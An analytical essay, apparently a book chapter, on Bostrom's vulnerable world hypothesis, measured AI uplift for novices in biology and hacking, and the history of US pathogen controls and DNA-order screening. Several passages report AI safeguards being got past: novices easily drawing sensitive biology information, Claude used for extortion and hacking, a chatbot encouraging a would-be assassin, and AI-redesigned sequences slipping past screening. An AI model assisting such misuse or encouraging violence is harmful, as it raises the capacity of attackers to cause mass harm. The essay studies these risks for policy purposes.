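Officials in the earlier cases monitored only particular places, purchases or communications. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019, asks whether such limited monitoring could ever be too little. It considers a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that anything less than near-total surveillance would fail to contain it. Nobody has found such a weapon. But AI systems might give ordinary people skills that only trained biologists or hackers used to have, and researchers have begun to measure how far this has happened.

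### The easy bomb

Bostrom begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and Szilard could not have persuaded them to keep quiet without hinting at the reason. If the government had banned physics research, dismissed students would have wondered together what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. The government also could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries, so it could not have prevented bomb-making by controlling the materials.

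Eventually people would start destroying cities, out of ideology, for ransom or just to see what would happen. In Bostrom's more optimistic scenario, governments respond with paid informers, frequent raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic scenario, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.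 There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would help to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people, whom no punishment would deter, the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Several hundred of them could devastate civilization without coordinating if each destroyed a city. One successful attack with a pathogen that could kill billions would be enough, even if it took five people a year of work.

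Reducing the number of such people would help less than one might expect, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose 10,000 people would use it, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands. Halving the 10,000 removes only about a third of one of these four ranges on a logarithmic scale, so the risk falls by

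log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075

or 7.5%. Bostrom's own figure is a reduction of 5% or 10%.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could contain such a weapon. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or police unit. The system blurs intimate images, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse.

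Bostrom calculates that the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. That is roughly $1.1 trillion a year, about what the United States spent on extra domestic security in the decade after 2001. The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. If each took five minutes to check, about 370,000 officers could handle one false alarm per person a year, but one per person a day would require 135 million.

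Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. The saving therefore depends on using the system for everyday policing from the start, a use that critics of smaller systems fear will come through function creep.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He also describes dangers that watching individuals would not remove, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first. His practical suggestions are much narrower than the panopticon, which he does not propose. They include background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few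 closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines.

Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction at any time. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

### Is destruction becoming easier?

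In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was heading towards anything like the easy bomb. He had never seen a data series showing that guns, germs and hacking were letting ever smaller groups do more damage, as many people in the technology industry believed. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do; the most lethal weapons need large support teams.

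Kelly's claim is probably too strong. One truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, although an arsonist in a crowded theatre might have killed as many in 1800. Hanson's point weakens the claim that history already shows a disaster approaching. It weakens Bostrom's argument less, because that argument requires only one exceptional invention, which might not show up in earlier trends. Hanson also worried that policies designed for extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad, partly because it is hard to weigh an extreme scenario that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

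The apocalyptic residual may also be less dangerous than its size suggests. An attacker needs motive, skill and materials. If one in 10,000 of the 8,000 had the skill to make a particular pathogen, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.8. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but neither carried out a mass-casualty attack with them. Many terrorists also want something from the people they threaten, which gives governments other ways of dealing with them. An AI system that supplied the missing skill could greatly increase the expected number of capable attackers without adding to the 8,000.

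### Tyranny and false alarms

A government that could watch everyone might be impossible to remove. Bostrom accepts this, and suggests dividing control so that the system can operate only if several independent parties agree. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a careless one begun in a crisis. Higgs's account of crises partly supports this, since frightened officials do turn to existing plans. But a finished system is much easier to abuse than a plan. Internal rules also have a discouraging record in the United States, where analysts at the National Security Agency needed reasonable suspicion to search the main archive of telephone records, but not to search the stored results of earlier searches.

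A tyranny might also last much longer than the devastation that surveillance is meant to prevent. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, and humanity could perhaps recover from that level within a few generations. A tyranny that detected every conspiracy within an hour of its forming might never end. Someone could therefore think the hypothesis is probably true and still reject near-total surveillance. If a single release of a pathogen could start a pandemic, every country would need the system, so somebody would have to impose it on countries that refused.

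Repression may also produce more people who want mass destruction. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. Police torture of anarchists in Spain led to revenge attacks, which is stronger evidence than a novel. On Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, however, doubling or halving the number of such people would change the risk of devastation only slightly. The effect would matter more for ordinary terrorism. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments know which ones to avoid. The map would need careful guarding, because attackers could use it to learn where to look.

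False alarms would be worse if the authorities acted on predictions. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. Achieving even that ratio would require better prediction than anyone has. The hypothetical check at the start of this history was very accurate, yet at a base rate of one in a million it flagged about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. The panopticon might do better because it would watch people's actions directly, although somebody assembling a weapon from glass, metal and a battery could look much like somebody repairing a torch.

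### Making society harder to harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and ask how to reduce the damage. By one estimate, the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Limits on who can build or use a given capability therefore weaken over time. They also obstruct useful work, such as medical research that relies on the same knowledge as building a weapon.

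Bernardi and colleagues divide the alternatives into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean governments agreeing to prosecute hackers across borders, which discourages attempts. Defence could mean engineers finding and repairing flaws first, which makes an attack more likely to fail. Remedy could mean backup generators that keep hospitals running if the attack succeeds. Generators collect no information about anyone, and they work equally well after a storm.

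Some forms of adaptation involve monitoring, such as requiring people to prove they are human before opening a social media account. Adaptation also has limits, since nothing would protect a city from the easy bomb, and vaccines and air filters would reduce the toll of an engineered pandemic without preventing it. But each improvement in defence reduces the number of weapons for which a government would need to consider mass surveillance. Most of these measures are useful even if the feared attack never comes, so they are much easier to justify than the panopticon when the risk is uncertain.

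### What novices can do with AI

Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a tool gives someone beyond what was already available. The best way to measure it is to randomly assign some people to use AI and others to work without it, then compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading large language models of the time, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

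Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent both with no benefit and with AI more than doubling the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

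Even a modest effect could matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose amateurs have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI helped the whole project as much as it helped with a typical task in the trial, the expected toll would rise to about 1,400, with a plausible range of 740 to 2,620. The one-in-1,000 chance is invented and nobody knows the true one, but the example shows why a finding of "no significant difference" is less reassuring when the possible harm is this large.

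A second study found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions with expert scores. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

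These results are less dramatic than they sound, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, so a few unusual individuals could have affected the results. Answering questions about an experiment is also much easier than carrying it out. The two studies are consistent if the models of 2025 supplied knowledge well but could not make up for a lack of practical skill.

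Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, question that explanation. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations from the 2025 trial for one task that began with a planning decision. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group chose suitable materials and that only 12 of them succeeded (21%). The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, which would put the success rate among them at 41%. The models had often given bad advice, but the models of 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

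This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but not how much. The people who ended up with a workable plan may have been more capable to begin with, and this was only one of several difficult tasks. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. Staff of SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, contributed to that article, the notebook analysis and the computer-based study, so the three are not fully independent, although other organisations also took part in the last two.

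### What Anthropic concludes about its newest models

AI companies also assess their own models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, concludes that the models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It places them, with some uncertainty, below a higher threshold at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that the previous version of Mythos, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". As a precaution, OpenAI began treating some of its models as highly capable in biology in July 2025.

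Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it released on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched an earlier version with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Until Anthropic relaxed this restriction, the model presumably also refused to help students revise for biology exams.

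Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its models have passed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company has a reason to overstate the danger, because a dangerous model sounds impressive, and a reason to understate it, because heavy restrictions drive customers away. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

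Experts may be better able than novices to use AI help. Five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September all involved scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Helping states and trained biologists would make serious attacks more likely without putting them within reach of ordinary individuals, which is Bostrom's concern. It also calls for narrower monitoring, because a government can watch a few hundred specialised laboratories without watching everyone who owns a laptop.

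### Hacking

AI has changed hacking more visibly than biology, because a hacker works entirely on a computer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and that a Chinese state-backed group had used it against about 30 targets. The extortion case fits the definition of a cheap attack capability, since the work would previously have taken a skilled team. In its September assessment, Anthropic rated its new models as the most capable at hacking of any it had released.

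Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs millions of websites, and news of it leaks before most owners have installed the fix. Attackers with AI could then quickly work out how to exploit the flaw. The owners could protect themselves by installing the fix at once or taking their sites offline for a day or two. Some service would be lost, but no new monitoring of the public would be needed.

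Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain an advantage by using the most capable models to fix flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. The advantage depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Small websites and old hospital equipment may go without them for years.

### Terrorists, and the problem of waiting

Terrorists have so far used generative AI mostly to write, translate and transcribe propaganda. It can also speed up research on targets, but much of that information was already online. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle after discussing with a chatbot his plan to kill the Queen. The chatbot had encouraged him but gave him no new means of doing it. Terrorists usually prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and close at hand, such as knives or vehicles. Investigators have not confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack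 to a terrorist organisation, although officials have warned about terrorist cyberattacks for years.

Overstating the danger is also harmful. It diverts attention and money from likelier attacks, and fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The record of past attacks is good evidence of what most terrorists choose, but much weaker evidence of what a rare group with scientific training and a wish for mass death would do, because there have been too few such groups to study.

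Waiting for better evidence is also risky because the evidence arrives late. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared the following February, and the analysis of the models' mistakes came out in November 2026. By then the models in the trial were more than a year out of date. For a pathogen that spreads between people, the first clear proof of uplift might be an outbreak. Bostrom's argument about timing is strongest for such pathogens, and Jia and colleagues similarly warn against relying on novices' lack of skill.

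But governments can act early without watching everyone. If a check affects a few thousand buyers or laboratories and has an expiry date, a government that overestimates the danger can easily end it. Near-total surveillance would be harder to undo, and the present evidence falls far short of justifying it. Governments could also shorten the delay by paying for ongoing laboratory trials, with a new group of novices every few months using the most capable models at the time.

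## Pathogen controls and the screening of DNA orders, 2001 to 2026

In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history. Congress tightened control over who could handle dangerous microbes, and the government installed air sensors in major cities. Officials later turned their attention to companies that make DNA to order, because a laboratory can build some viruses from their genetic sequence alone.

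### Vetting the scientists

The United States already had a list of dangerous microbes. In 1995 a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail order, and the supplier grew suspicious when he called to ask why the order had not arrived. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the pathogens and toxins that most threatened the public, known as select agents. Laboratories had to register if they transferred these agents, but not if they only stored them.

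The Patriot Act barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. Restricted persons include people with criminal records and foreigners from designated countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. A 2002 law extended registration to every laboratory that keeps or uses a listed agent and, according to the Select Agent Program, made the attorney general responsible for a security risk assessment of each person who needs access. In practice, the FBI checks names and fingerprints against government databases. This monitoring is narrow, since it affects some thousands of people at a few hundred organisations, and all of them know about it.

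The main burden fell on research. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman said that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. CMU Portugal, a partnership that includes the university, reported that the cost of a paper rose two- to five-fold overall.

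The laws probably caused only part of that rise. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding after the letters, and much of the money went on secure laboratories and vaccine development, which yield few papers per dollar. The number of papers, authors and organisations in the field grew, but so did turnover among authors, which did not increase in research on an unlisted bacterium that the team used for comparison. The laws also seriously harmed some individuals. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed.

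The new rules were poorly suited to the crime that prompted them. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for decades at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a multimillion-dollar settlement.

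If the FBI was right about Ivins, registration would not have stopped him, because his laboratory was the kind that qualifies. Nor would a check for criminal convictions or a foreign passport, and he kept his access for years after the new rules took effect. The controls are better suited to stopping an outsider who wants to buy or steal a pathogen, like the man who ordered plague. Meanwhile, the growth of biodefence research gave more people an insider's access.

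In 2012 the government added a rule that did address insiders. Laboratories must now assess, and keep assessing, whether staff who handle the most dangerous agents are suitable. These assessments are more intrusive than a database check, but they apply to fewer people and are meant to detect warning signs like those in Ivins's psychiatric history.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace a policy on risky pathogen research that was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new version came out in July 2026. The director of the National Institutes of Health wrote that it rests partly on the principle that some research is too dangerous to pursue at all, in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy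 calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### Sensors in the air

BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began in 2003, monitors air instead of people. Units in more than 30 metropolitan areas pull air through filters. Technicians take the filters to public health laboratories, which test them for traces of microbes that an attacker might release. Confirming a result can take up to 36 hours, according to GAO. Many infections take longer than that to cause symptoms, so a working system could let doctors hand out antibiotics in time.

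The system had cost about $1 billion by 2012 (Los Angeles Times, 2012). From 2003 to 2014 it produced 149 mistaken detections. DHS officials denied that these were false positives, because the sensors had detected something real, even if harmless. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the term anyway, according to *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The CDC scientists were right for practical purposes, since a mayor deciding whether to distribute antibiotics needs to know whether there has been an attack.

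The sensors raised few false alarms, one per city every two or three years. But there was no known attack in that time for them to detect, so the only alarms local officials had seen were false.

More basically, nobody knew whether BioWatch would detect a real attack. HSToday reported that DHS wanted the system to detect releases large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but after 12 years had set no technical standard for judging whether it could. DHS had also planned an automated version, at an estimated cost of $5.8 billion up to 2028, according to GAO, but cancelled it in April 2014. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) advised against any upgrade until DHS had established what the existing equipment could do.

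DHS dropped another set of improvements to BioWatch in 2018 because they were not cost-effective, and then planned to replace the system. GAO's *Biodefense* notes that an earlier upgrade had relied on sensors that could not distinguish dangerous agents from pollen or dust, and that DHS now hoped to make such sensors work by adding machine learning. In a follow-up some time after May 2021, GAO still did not consider its 2015 recommendation fully met.

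BioWatch cost $87 million in the year before the 2015 review. If early warning of a major attack would save 2,000 lives, and regulators value each at $5 million, the warning is worth $10 billion. BioWatch would then break even by giving one such warning every 115 years, assuming that its sensors work. The case against BioWatch is that it may be useless. Hardly anyone could call it intrusive, because its filters do not record who walked past.

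### How companies screen a DNA order

A DNA synthesis company receives a genetic sequence as a string of letters, makes the molecule and posts it to the customer. In 2002 scientists in New York used made-to-order DNA to build a working virus, and one of them described the study as a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what the industry did next. Only some companies screened their orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a house in London. Five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed a common protocol.

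Under that protocol, the customer gives a name, an institution and a delivery address with the order, and the company checks the name against government lists. Software then compares the DNA, and the proteins it would produce, with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with large public collections of sequences. If the closest match is to a regulated organism, the software flags the order.

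An expert reviews each flagged order. Many genes in dangerous organisms have ordinary functions and also occur in harmless relatives, so the expert can often clear an order quickly. If the sequence could contribute to harm, the company asks who the customer is, whether the laboratory does that kind of research and what the DNA is for. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent British, American and industry standards all share this tiered approach, in which everyone has to prove their identity but only people who order sequences of concern have to show a legitimate use. The company then fills or refuses the order, and it can report the customer to the authorities if its suspicions remain.

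Screening also flags orders from government scientists. In June 2025 NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, ordered pieces of viral genomes to make materials that help laboratories develop diagnostic tests. The screening software worked as intended and flagged the order, so the supplier made NIST go through further customer checks, although it was a harmless customer.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

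In October 2010, the US health department issued its first guidance on screening DNA orders. The department asked companies to screen double-stranded DNA against pathogens already controlled by law, check customers and keep records for eight years, but compliance was voluntary. Some commenters on the draft wanted customers to be able to appeal refused orders. Epstein and colleagues recount that officials rejected this because companies could already turn orders down for many reasons. That reasoning is weaker when several companies follow the same official advice, because a scientist refused by one may be unable to order from another.

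Revised guidance in 2023 covered RNA, shorter sequences, manufacturers of DNA-making machines, and harmful sequences from organisms not on any official list. The White House's 2024 framework was the first tied to federal funding. From 26 April 2025, federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that declared they followed it.

The framework's first version, in April 2024, covered every sequence found only in a regulated organism. After companies and scientists objected, the final version in September covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That exempted orders for a dangerous organism's harmless genes, although the framework asked companies to start screening beyond the regulated list in 2026.

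In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework. In an order of 5 May 2025 that also stopped the research policy, he told officials to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, agencies would publish a new version when it was ready. The new version took 18 months, and researchers had no settled rule to follow in the meantime.

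The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI, which campaigns against nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. The health department will now publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

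A researcher who violates the rules can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore probably police their own scientists closely, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects much more work for their biosafety officers. Wang (2026) reports his comments in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, along with those of Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

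| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Private suppliers as well | Pending, along with a House bill |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
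| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law |

According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), the European proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and legislators are likely to adopt it in 2027. In the United States, NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier.

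Many DNA suppliers also want mandatory screening, because they already pay to screen orders and have to compete with firms that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly designed law could protect the large ones from competition. Support extends well beyond the industry. Heads of AI companies and their critics signed an open letter, reported by GEN in June 2026, that asked Congress for mandatory screening and record keeping.

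DNA screening has not grown in the way Higgs describes. Companies began it themselves, without an attack to prompt them, and the rules were rolled back for a while when a new president took office. The November policy has no expiry date, but it calls for a review at least every four years, and a future president could withdraw it.

### False alarms and delays

Companies rarely publish how many orders they flag, so the burden on customers is hard to measure. Tests of the screening software give limited evidence. NIST sent unlabelled sequences to the developers of several tools, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a harder test, in which four systems agreed on more than 80% of 1.1 million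 sequences, including many from harmless relatives of controlled organisms. Some of the remaining disagreement was over what counts as dangerous, which better software cannot settle. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed some sequences redesigned with AI, and that developers had then updated the tools.

Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, and 5,000 of them contain a sequence of concern. If the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags

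4,750 + 9,950 = 14,700 orders

of which perhaps one, and in most years none, comes from somebody planning an attack. As a way of identifying attackers this is hopeless. As a reason to ask a customer a question it is quite reasonable, because at 15 minutes for each flag the work would occupy about two full-time experts. A false positive usually means a delay and some emails.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a seemingly low cost of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who order gene-length DNA, but also identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening. Even a low cost can be a barrier because the price of DNA has fallen steeply while experts' salaries have not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price of each order.

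No well-documented public case exists of DNA screening stopping an attacker, but this is weak evidence against screening because very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon. A break-even calculation will favour almost any measure against a deliberate pandemic. If screening costs $50 million a year and such a pandemic would do $5 trillion of damage, screening has to cut the yearly probability by only one in 100,000 to break even. The same reasoning would justify BioWatch. The case for screening is stronger because testers can place trial orders and see what it misses, and the November policy directs NIST to do so.

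### Who sees the orders

A DNA order can reveal a company's unpublished drug or a scientist's next project, and customers worry mainly about commercial secrets. The manufacturer has to see the sequence to make the DNA, but it may also send the sequence to an outside screening firm, and a reviewer may need to read it.

The larger change in November concerns reports to the government. Under earlier guidance, a company was to contact the FBI if it could not resolve its doubts about a customer. NTI reports that verified screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, while suppliers continue to report unresolved concerns. In the invented example, the authorities could receive 14,700 reports a year, nearly all about legitimate scientists, instead of the few dozen the FBI might otherwise have received. Under Europe's rules on explosives ingredients, by contrast, sellers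 report only the transactions they consider suspicious.

Direct reporting helps because an official who sees flags from several suppliers can notice a pattern that no single supplier could. NIST has not yet set the reporting procedures. It could have screeners withhold customers' names until a human has reviewed the flag, and have agencies delete records of cleared orders after a few months. Without such rules, the FBI may acquire a permanent register of who studies dangerous pathogens.

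### Screening an order without reading it

Cryptography can keep an order secret from the outside screener. SecureDNA, a free system that began as an MIT project in 2019, breaks each order into short fragments and compares them with a database of hazards in scrambled form. According to SecureDNA, the scrambling is a one-way transformation that several servers perform together, so no single machine has access to the underlying data.

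The basic mathematics is fairly simple. The manufacturer's computer turns a fragment into a number *x* and raises it to a random secret power *r*. It sends the result, *x*^*r*, to a group of servers that share a secret key *k*, with no server holding the whole key. Together they raise what they receive to the power *k* and send it back. The manufacturer's computer then removes its own secret:

(*x*^(*rk*))^(1/*r*) = *x*^*k*

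The hazard database stores each dangerous fragment *h* only as *h*^*k*. A fragment *x* matches *h* if *x*^*k* equals *h*^*k*. The servers receive only *x*^*r*, which looks random to them. In the kind of arithmetic used, recovering *h* from *h*^*k* is impractical, so someone who stole the database could not simply read off the dangerous sequences.

This bears on the third step of the proportionality test, the search for a less intrusive method. If a scrambled comparison catches as much as an open one, it is hard to justify sending readable orders to an outside firm. But the manufacturer still sees everything it makes, and somebody has to examine a flagged order in readable form. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, an introduction to the subject, notes that a flagged order can be difficult to judge when its sequence matches no known organism. Suppliers must also keep records for eight years, and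 encryption does not change that.

A hidden list is also harder to challenge. Customers cannot see why the system flagged them or whether someone has added sequences for another purpose. Independent testers with access to the list could largely solve this problem. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the official list and the method for deciding what belongs on it.

### Suppliers and machines outside the system

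The consortium includes roughly 80% of the industry, according to the think tank report *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, published by IFP. Attackers can choose their supplier, so this figure doesn't measure the share of attackers that screening would stop. Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller suppliers had screened inconsistently. China has no national screening rule, though its largest suppliers belong to the consortium. Foreign companies have a reason to comply if they want to sell to federally funded American customers, but a supplier with only private customers has little incentive to pay for screening. A broader law would affect innocent customers only slightly, since most already buy from companies that screen.

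IFP's June 2026 plan, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, aims for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A second goal is for public information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, could bypass the suppliers. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the many machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take old machines back. Checking each job on a machine is more intrusive than checking its buyer once, because it creates a continuing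 record of what a laboratory makes. A scrambled comparison would be particularly useful here, since no manufacturer needs to read the sequence.

### Pressure to widen the checks

Supporters of screening already want to extend it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the plans of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work. The plans include safeguards for contract research firms, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and better ways of reporting signs of misuse to the police. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* proposes a standard for recording how a customer designed a sequence that resembles nothing in nature. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has developed a trial method of marking AI-generated proteins so that DNA companies can recognise them.

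These proposals differ greatly in how much they would reveal about innocent people. A supplier of live pathogens has few customers, and most of them already work under the select agent rules, so checking them adds little surveillance. Design records would cover much more of ordinary research and could expose a company's methods. A mark showing only that an approved AI tool produced a sequence would reveal far less, provided it did not identify the user.

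Monrad and colleagues also acknowledge that advances in AI and laboratory techniques could make DNA screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Few advocates of a monitoring programme say in advance what would lead them to give it lower priority. Gronvall already considers screening only one of many necessary tools, because people can obtain or alter pathogens without buying synthetic DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

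## Proposals to monitor computing power, 2022 to 2026

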